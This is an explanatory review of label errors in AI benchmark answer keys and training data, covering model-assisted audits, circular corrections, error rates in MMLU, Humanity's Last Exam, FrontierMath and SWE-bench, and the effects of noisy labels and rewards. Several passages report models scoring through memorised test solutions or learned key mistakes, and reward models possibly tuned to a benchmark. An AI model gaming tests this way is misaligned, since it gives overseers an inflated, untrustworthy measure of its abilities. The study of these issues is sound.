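The method can also flag a correct label. On a hard science question, weak models may guess while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, producing the same pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel suspect this explains the six questions flagged in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test whose expert-written key they assumed to be correct. They describe the output as "a review queue and not a relabeling". The method needs many models. Of the first 100 flags, 98 percent were right when all 114 models were used, but only 71 percent were right with seven.

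The audit set aside the 27 questions on which every model rejected the key, because there was no difference between weak and strong models to analyse. Land and Bikel checked these questions by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective.

In other settings, unanimous failure is weaker evidence of a wrong label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. All 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a settled answer, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. The other 39 percent had a correct label, so deleting every image that all the models got wrong would also remove some of the hardest valid images.

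### When models choose and people decide

Using models to select which labels people review can save a lot of work. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets that translate English sentences into logical formulas, and found errors in about 42 percent of the annotations in each. With help from language models, a person could reach 90 percent accuracy after reviewing 20 percent of one dataset and 5 percent of the other.

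Philippov and colleagues used this division of labour for their word-sense key. They started with 4,917 items that another team had already corrected in 2022, ran GPT-5.5 on them in eight configurations, and flagged the 363 items for which at least six configurations chose a different sense from the label. Three lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items without knowing the old labels or the models' choices.

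The lexicographers changed 211 labels and confirmed 96, and the other 56 items dropped out of the test. In one sentence, American companies had won stakes in "two of the 10 auctioned fields". According to the old key, these were pieces of cleared land. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields.

Philippov and colleagues then rescored the models' existing answers. GPT-5.5 gained credit for 190 items and lost it for 5, which raised its accuracy from 91.8 to 95.6 percent.

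This result suggests that GPT-5.5 had not memorised the test. The old labels were public, so they may have been in its training data. A model that had memorised them would repeat them and lose marks on the changed items. GPT-5.5 gave the old answer on only 5 of the 211 changed items. It gave the new answer on 190, and it can't have memorised the new labels because they didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

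The argument is sound, but the figures for GPT-5.5 make it look stronger than it is. The lexicographers saw only items on which most GPT-5.5 runs had already disagreed with the old label, so correcting the labels could hardly lower the model's score. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer test, because Anthropic released it after the selection. Under the corrected labels, it gained 177 items and lost 17. If it had memorised the old key, it should have repeated many more than 17 of the 211 old labels. Philippov and colleagues call this "evidence, not proof", and the models may still have memorised correct uses of the words from other texts.

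Land and Bikel found the opposite pattern in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses. On questions about which response is better, it agreed with 78 percent of the flagged labels, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Agreeing with answers that stronger models reject suggests that a model was trained on the answer key or that its developers tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't inspect the training data to confirm this.

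### Are the corrections circular?

In the word-sense project, people decided every reviewed label, but they reviewed only the labels where GPT-5.5's answer differed from the old key. They therefore missed any mistake that GPT-5.5 shared with the key, and their corrections could raise GPT-5.5's score but hardly lower it.

Suppose an answer key has 1,000 labels, 40 of them wrong. A model is right on 940 of the 960 items with sound labels. It is also right on 30 of the mislabelled items, but gives the same wrong answer as the key on the other 10. Its true accuracy is 97 percent. The old key gives it 95 percent, because it marks those 30 right answers as wrong and those 10 wrong answers as right. If reviewers fix only the 30 wrong labels that differ from the model's answers, its score rises to 98 percent. The corrected key is more accurate than the old one, but it now overstates the model's accuracy.

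Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours language models and say they can't remove the effect. Older, specialised programs benefited much less from the new key. One of them, ConSeC, gained 113 items and lost 79. The language models may really be better, but some of the gap could come from the selection.

There is also evidence that models share mistakes. In a sentence about a "negotiation text", all three top models chose the old key's sense, but all three lexicographers chose another. The item came up for review only because at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 runs had disputed the label, although the run used for scoring had not. On the reviewed items, with closely related senses merged, pairs of top models agreed more than pairs of lexicographers, with an average kappa of 0.93 versus 0.81.

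However, the lexicographers kept the old label on about a quarter of the flagged items, so they weren't simply approving what the models suggested. The corrections also don't seem to favour GPT-5.5 over its closest rivals. On the reviewed items that stayed in the test, it scored 66.1 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 68.1 percent, a difference too small to be reliable. So the 211 new labels are probably much better than the old ones. The circularity objection is stronger against the labels that nobody reviewed, and against small differences in score between language models and other kinds of program.

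Circularity can arise even without automatic flagging. Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote a set of Dutch word puzzles for *The Shared Word* and checked by hand that each had only one answer. They later examined answers marked wrong from several models and one person, found seven puzzles with other valid solutions, and added those solutions to the key. The correction was fair, but it could only raise scores, and the key could still lack valid answers that none of them gave.

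### Safeguards and their costs

In a blind review, reviewers judge each item before seeing its old label or a model's answer. The word-sense review was only partly blind. To make long lists of senses easier to use, the software highlighted senses marked as plausible in an earlier annotation or by a model. The lexicographers were told that highlights were not hints, but nobody measured whether the highlights influenced them.

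Showing annotators a model's predictions could have a large effect on the labels they choose. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of labels for ImageNet's validation images, made by annotators who could see model predictions. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the model had caught real mistakes. It probably had, but they also warn that predictions may sway annotators, and the acceptance rate can't distinguish corrected mistakes from answers accepted because of that influence.

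Blind reviewers miss some errors because they work alone. In Guo's study, one annotator working blind found wrong labels on 41 percent of the images in one part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark. After correcting for errors the annotator had missed, Guo put the figure at 57 percent. Replacing the annotator with models would not have solved this. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, two model judges found errors in 4 percent of the images, while the annotator found them in 10 percent.

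*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise for labelling what a sentence reveals about its speaker. Annotators record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. This takes a second round of work, but it keeps the independent judgements and catches oversights. For example, a model's answer revealed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which the annotators had missed.

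Outside evidence is even better when it exists, but finding it is too slow for 50,000 images. Volkov and colleagues changed one ImageNet label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a snake that looks almost identical, and confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Blind review can't correct labels that never reach a reviewer. To estimate how many of those are wrong, people have to check a random sample of unflagged items. Philippov and colleagues instead compared the 4,554 unreviewed labels with the answers of five model families that had not taken part in the flagging. Only 16 labels were rejected by all five. This suggests that few of the unreviewed labels contain errors that models can detect, but the comparison can't find wrong labels when the models make the same mistake.

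Checking a random sample takes a lot of work for the few errors it finds. If the lexicographers had checked 300 unflagged items and found no mistakes, they could have been 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 1 percent (3/300). That would still have allowed for up to about 45 wrong labels among the 4,554, and it would have increased their workload by more than 80 percent. Mixing such a sample in with the flagged items also keeps reviewers from assuming that every label they see is suspect.

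Versioned keys let others find and undo the effects of circularity, though they don't prevent it. Philippov and colleagues published their key as a fixed first version, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change and a record of each lexicographer's choice. Any corrections will go into a second version. A score means little unless it is reported with the version of the key used. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 85.4 percent on the original key, 91.8 percent on the 2022 revision and 95.6 percent on the latest one. To compare an old model with a new one, researchers need the old model's individual answers or a way to run it again.

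Even carefully corrected labels will probably need correcting again. Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but they kept having to revise the rules as new cases came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and then go back over images they had already labelled. Guo compared Volkov and colleagues' labels with those from an earlier ImageNet correction, in which people accepted or rejected labels proposed by models. The two corrections agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of the images.

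Correcting a benchmark also doesn't automatically correct its copies. Land and Bikel traced a problem about prey dropped by a hawk through three benchmarks. The original had the correct distance, 209.1 metres. The makers of the second introduced an error when they turned the problem into a multiple-choice question, and the third copied the wrong key. A correction to the second would reach the third only if the third's maintainers had recorded where the question came from and checked for updates.

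## How many answers in well-known tests are wrong, and does it change the rankings?

Auditors have found faulty items in many well-known tests, from about 1 in 700 in a set of handwritten digits to about 2 in 5 in a set of very hard mathematics problems. Correcting the answer key usually raises scores without changing the models' rankings much. The rankings can change when some models have learned the key's mistakes, and they are most likely to change when the best models are close to full marks.

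### Ten test sets in 2021

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller published the first systematic count of label errors across many test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. It covered six sets of images, three of text and one of sound. The researchers used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw the recorded label and the label a model predicted, and could choose either, both or neither. The researchers counted a recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it alone. For the two largest sets, they checked a sample of the flagged items and used it to estimate the total number of errors.

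| Test set | Contents | Flagged items checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photos of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
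| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 2,500 (sample) | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 (sample) | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3 percent. On average, workers confirmed 51 percent of the labels the method flagged as errors, so about half of the flagged labels were correct.

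These rates are minimums, because nobody had checked the unflagged items. To estimate what the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photos, about half of them unflagged. They spent 67 seconds on each photo, versus 5 seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers, and found fault with 16 percent of the unflagged labels. Since 89 percent of ImageNet's labels were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the whole set's error rate from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent.

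More than half of the faulty unflagged photos fitted two labels, such as one labelled "mantis" that also shows a fence. Not counting these as errors would cut the rate among unflagged photos from 16 to about 7 percent. Estimates for a single test can therefore range from 6 to 20 percent, depending on how closely people look and what they count as an error.

The 2021 study compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet to find out whether the errors affected rankings. Removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 mislabelled photos for which most workers had agreed on a better label, correcting the labels changed the ranking greatly. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels of these photos and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better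 at learning the patterns in the labellers' mistakes, but they did not establish whether this happened in training or when developers chose designs that scored well on the test.

The way the photos were selected may explain part of the result. A ResNet-50 network flagged them, so the confirmed errors are probably photos on which networks of that family do unusually well. But ResNet-18 also beat ResNet-50 on these photos, which this kind of selection would not produce.

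The mislabelled photos with a clear correction made up only 2.9 percent of the test, too few to change the overall ranking. The researchers then raised that share by removing correctly labelled photos at random. At about 9 percent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, the small network VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 when the share rose by about 5 percentage points. The often-quoted finding that a smaller network can beat a larger one therefore comes from a noisier test than the real one. Even with the errors that the experts found among unflagged photos, the share with a clearly better label is only 5 or 6 percent. The finding is more relevant to companies that test models on their own data, which is often labelled less carefully.

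### MMLU and its translations

For years, the standard knowledge test for language models was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Models now score above 90 percent on it, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked a subset of the questions by hand and recorded the type of each error they found. They traced questions to their original sources where they could. The study calls the share of errors "non-negligible". It also found that repairing the questions automatically was difficult, even with the annotators' error types as input.

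A newer audit used models to choose which questions to check. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of them, the models shared an answer that conflicted with the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases and the models' answer was right in 61, so when strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is usually wrong. The 63 errors are 1.2 percent of the questions tested, but the real share is probably higher, because this method is likely to miss mistakes in the key that the models repeat.

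Translation can add far more errors than the original contained. When Ingimundarson and colleagues checked 28 items from a machine-translated Icelandic MMLU, they judged fewer than 10 percent valid. The sample was small and the three annotators often disagreed, so the exact figure is unreliable. Their criteria also covered clumsy language, which a model may still understand. Other faults make an item unanswerable. In an Icelandic reading test, for example, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the translation gave the word for the bird.

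### Humanity's Last Exam

The people who wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam also supplied the answers, and reviewers did not have to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, later used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers against published literature. It concluded that about 29 percent were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

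The exam's organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. Part of the gap may come from how many reviewers had to dissent before a question was flagged. The rate is higher if one is enough than if several are required.

The most thorough revision so far comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution separately. Several models also attempted every question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Two teams independently proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged and 1,143 needed revision. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the knowledge to check them.

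Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so they don't show that 73 percent of the answers were wrong. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many changed the question or the answer. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 percentage points on the full text-only test and 29.94 points on the subset with a revised problem or answer. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, that subset makes up 7.78 / 29.94 = 26 percent of the test. Four of the other six models give the same figure, and the other two give 24 and 29 percent.

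Most of the faulty answers were incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted, with the share ranging from about 70 percent in chemistry to 97 percent in biology and medicine. Some corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts tokens and a second accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the share of tokens the second model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The old answer was less than 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The new answer is exactly 1, as the formula predicts. An engineer could defend the old answer, so the question may be badly worded.

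The table shows how the corrections affected scores:

| Model | Full test, old key | Full test, new key | Revised questions, old key | Revised questions, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
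| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

No model overtook another on the full test under the new key, although two that had been tied now had different scores. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

With the new key, every model did better on the revised questions than on the test as a whole. This is expected, because an easy question was likely to pass the organisers' difficulty check only if its listed answer was wrong.

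The old key also made models look more overconfident than they were, because it could count confident correct answers as mistakes. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions.

Models helped to check the questions, so the new key may favour the kind of answer that models give. Alibaba also develops Qwen3-Max, one of the seven models compared. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the full test, but four of the other six models gained more, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

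The original exam is going out of use. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has moved it to its list of legacy evaluations and replaced it with HLE-Diamond in its main index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes HLE-Diamond as a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Scores on this set aren't comparable with scores on the original 2,500 questions.

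### Mathematics and programming

Wrong keys turn up even where a calculation or a computer can check the answer. School arithmetic has them, as with the question about two neighbours and their apples, and they were common in one of the hardest mathematics tests.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a closer review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Errors survived the original vetting because few people can check such problems, and each one takes them a long time.

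SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that marks patches by running tests, was itself a corrected version of an earlier benchmark. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and published the best 500 in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the details of its later audit. The company took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

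- In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentions.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, even if all the unaudited tasks are sound.

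Some models passed tests that a correct solution would normally fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an "edit_only" parameter, which the task description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had been added to the software around the version used in the task. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

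The replacement had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while engineers working separately put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

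### What wrong answers do to a score

A simple formula shows how errors in a key affect a model's score. Let e be the share of the key that is wrong and a the model's true accuracy, and assume that the model is equally accurate on items with right and wrong keys. It earns a mark in two situations. The first is when both the model and the key are right, which happens on (1 − e)a of the items. The second is when both are wrong and give the same answer. If m is the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches the wrong answer in the key, this adds e(1 − a)m. The score is therefore

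S = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)m

With e = 6 percent, a = 98 percent and m = 0.25, the score is 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.9215, or about 92.2 percent. Nearly all of the loss comes from correct answers that the key marks as wrong. m barely affects this score because the model makes so few mistakes.

A second model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would score 84.8 percent. The real gap between the two models is 8 points, but the gap in their scores is 7.4. In general, errors of this kind multiply the real gap by 1 − e − em, which is 0.925 here. They shrink the better model's measured lead, but they can't put the worse model ahead, except by chance on a small test.

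The result changes if a model has learned the key's mistakes. Suppose a third model is right on 95 percent of the items with sound keys, but repeats the key's mistake on 80 percent of the others. Its score is

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.941

or 94.1 percent. Its true accuracy is at most 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.905, or 90.5 percent, since it can be right on no more than the remaining 20 percent of the badly keyed items. Yet it beats the model that is right 98 percent of the time. It even beats a perfect model, which would score 94 percent. Random errors compress the differences between models, while errors that a model has learned can reverse them.

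The third model would overtake the 98 percent model by repeating only about 48 percent of the mistakes, rather than 80 percent. A model can reach that rate if the test's answers were in its training data, or if the same annotators labelled the training and test sets and made the same mistakes in both.

The rate was much lower on ImageNet, where even the networks that repeated the labellers' mistakes most often did so on only about 15 percent of the 1,428 mislabelled photos. These photos made up 2.9 percent of the test, so repeating the mistakes added less than half a percentage point to a network's score, which helps to explain why the overall ranking held.

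If the errors in Humanity's Last Exam had been random, correcting them should have widened the gap between the strongest and weakest models. Instead, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 narrowed slightly, from 20.5 to 19.2 points. On the revised questions, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had matched the old key about 20 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The two leaders may have learned some of the wrong answers from copies of the test. Alternatively, some of the questions may have been badly worded, and stronger models could work out what the writer had meant. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

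### Why errors matter most near the top

When models are weak, most of the items they fail are real mistakes. As they improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong answers in the key stays the same. With e = 6 percent and m = 0.25, the formula gives:

| True accuracy | Score | Share of failures on items with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 13% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 38% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 76% |
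| 99.5% | 93.5% | 93% |

A model whose true accuracy rises from 98 to 99.5 percent has eliminated three quarters of its real mistakes, but its score rises by only 1.4 points. Someone looking at the scores could easily conclude that progress had stalled. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, a slowdown that led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tasks were the cause. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84 percent, so the best models were already near that limit.

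Learned errors also affect the ranking more when scores are close to the limit. The best models differ by only a point or two on sound items, but in the example above a model can gain up to 6 points by repeating the key's mistakes. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than the whole field had gained in those six months.

A score above the limit is therefore a warning sign. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate reached 80.3 percent, but the engineers judged only 65.9 percent of the tasks to be sound, so at least 14.4 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. At least 5 points must then have come from tasks with other main faults, such as hidden requirements, which a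 model could meet only by a lucky guess or by having seen the solution before.

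## What happens to a model trained on wrong labels?

A model can learn the right answers from partly wrong labels if the errors are random and the correct label is still the most common one, though it needs more examples than it would with clean labels. If the errors follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern as if it were part of the task.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that every photo in a training set shows a dog or a fox, and that annotators choose the wrong label with probability h, whatever the photo shows. Among photos that look alike to the model, let p be the share that really show foxes. The share labelled "fox" is then

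(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2h)(p − ½)

As long as h is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when p is. The best classifier picks the more likely animal for each photo, so it is the same whether the labels are noisy or clean.

Label noise makes the right choice harder to find. Flipping a fraction h of binary labels at random multiplies the distance between each label's probability and one half by 1 − 2h, while the labels vary at least as much as before. Averaging over n examples reduces that variation by a factor of √n, so the model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many examples. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 percent noise, 4 times at 25 percent and 25 times at 40 percent, and at 50 percent the labels contain no information.

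Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose that annotators label 20 percent of the foxes as dogs, either at random or because they mistake every fox photographed in snow for a dog:

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| All foxes labelled "dog" | 20% | 20% |
| Foxes in snow labelled "dog" | 20% | 100% |
| Other foxes labelled "dog" | 20% | 0% |
| A well-trained model's answer for a fox in snow | fox | dog |

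Ten times as many photos would bring ten times as many snowy foxes labelled "dog", and the model would only become more confident.

### Memorising the errors

Large networks can also memorise labels one by one. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave 50,000 small photos random labels, leaving no pattern to learn. Standard image networks still learned to reproduce the training labels perfectly, but did no better than chance on new photos.

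Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorise exceptions later. When some training labels are wrong, accuracy on clean test data often rises and then falls during training, so stopping early can help.

In some early experiments, networks seemed almost immune to wrong labels. For *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled handwritten digit. A network trained on this mixture still recognised more than 90 percent of the test digits. This was possible because the correct label was still the most common one for each image. With ten possible digits, about 11 of an image's 101 labels are correct, and each wrong digit gets about 10.

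*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) later used more realistic errors, replacing correct training images with wrong ones that a web search had returned for the same class. At the same error rate, these did less harm than random labels, probably because a wrong search result often resembles a correct image. But the networks no longer clearly learned the common pattern before they learned the errors, and several remedies depend on that order.

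### Two remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is to correct the loss, the measure of disagreement that training reduces. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. It needs a confusion matrix, the table of annotators' errors that the Dawid-Skene method also uses, for example:

| True animal | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "fox" |
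|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The model first gives the probability that each animal is the true one. The training program then uses the table to work out how likely each recorded label is, and computes the loss from those probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "fox" 98 percent and the recorded label is "dog". The ordinary loss is −log 0.02 = 3.9. With the correction, the probability of the label "dog" is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.31, and the loss is 1.2. Over many clear photos of foxes, 30 percent of them labelled "dog", the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives "fox" 70 percent, while the corrected loss is lowest when it gives "fox" 100 percent.

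Developers can estimate the table from a small hand-checked sample or from the counts that confident learning produces. The method assumes that this estimate is good. Like confident learning, it also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. It would not help with the foxes in snow. The table would show that annotators label 20 percent of foxes as dogs, but every fox in snow has the label "dog", so the model would still learn to classify these foxes as dogs.

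The other remedy is to drop suspicious examples or give them less weight. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trained two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network learns from them. The share of examples they leave out rises during training towards the estimated rate of label errors. Using two networks makes each one less likely to keep reinforcing its own bad selections.

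This method assumes that wrong labels have a high loss, which is true if the model has learned the common pattern but not yet memorised the exceptions. A consistent mistake has a low loss, so if one annotator had correctly labelled a single snowy fox, the method would probably discard that label and keep the wrong ones. It can also discard correctly labelled rare animals, because they are hard to learn.

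### Mistaken preference ratings

Wrong labels reach language models mainly in post-training. In one common method, raters choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each response a score. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

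Random mistakes in raters' choices bring a reward model's scores closer together without changing their order. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 95 percent of the time, a score difference of 2.9. If 20 percent of the recorded choices are reversed, A is chosen only 77 percent of the time and the difference shrinks to 1.2, but A still scores higher. But a preference that many raters share, such as for longer or more confident answers, can give B the higher score. Every language model trained with that reward model will then learn to write more like B.

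Land and Bikel found that reward models tended to score above their own average on tests of which response people prefer, and below it on factual and mathematical tests. They suggest that response pairs with no clear winner may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples. That is reasonable if the noise is random, but averaging does not remove a shared bias.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate a reward model has to be. The researchers trained three copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using reward models that agreed with 85, 75 or 65 percent of human ratings. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers to 200 questions. The copy trained with the 85 percent reward model had a net advantage of only 4 points over the 75 percent copy, but did much better than the 65 percent copy.

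This experiment is weak evidence that wrong ratings are harmless. The less accurate reward models had trained for less time on the same ratings, so the experiment tested the effect of shorter training rather than wrong ratings. It also measured accuracy against human ratings, so any bias the raters shared would have counted as correct.

### Reinforcement learning against a faulty key

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check. The language model writes several responses to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. In a widely used version called GRPO, each response then gets an advantage:

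advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.7 and each incorrect one has −0.6. If the answer key is wrong and three of the eight responses match it, training makes that wrong answer more likely instead.

The checking program makes mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses to mathematics problems. The audit found that 38.5 percent of the responses were correct, and most of those had been rejected over language, formatting or notation.

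*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the effect of random reward errors depends on J, the share of correct responses that get a reward minus the share of wrong responses that get one. If J is positive, the model should reach the same final accuracy as with perfect rewards, but more slowly. If J is zero, it should drift, and if J is negative, it should get worse. When the checker flips every reward with probability h, J is 1 − 2h, the same factor as for noisy labels. In experiments on Python tasks with a small Qwen model, training switched from helping to harming when J fell below zero, as predicted.

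Experiments with larger models seem to conflict. Lv and colleagues picked problems at random and flipped the rewards for all responses to them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned rewards by coin toss or used an answer key consisting of wrong answers. Both concluded that models could still improve a great deal. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found only small losses when they flipped rewards for programming problems. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answer keys did lasting harm.

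| Study | Model and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | rewards flipped for 40% of problems | 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | random rewards | gain of 21.4 points, against 29.1 with the correct key |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | key of supposedly wrong answers | gain of 24.1 points, against 29.1 |
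| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | rewards flipped for 20% or 30% of groups | loss of up to 1 point at 20%, 2 points at 30% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | key of wrong answers, rechecked | 9.0 points below the correct key |
| Zhu and Kang | five larger models, database queries | human-written key, 62% faulty | 5.7 to 12.1 points below the corrected key |

The mathematics results in the table are for MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems.

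### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from errors in one of the answer keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed a correct answer written in a different form. After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 percent of the key. The two results are also closer than they first appear, because the model trained on the original key already scored 5 points below one trained on correct answers, and with the cleaned key the gap was 9 points.

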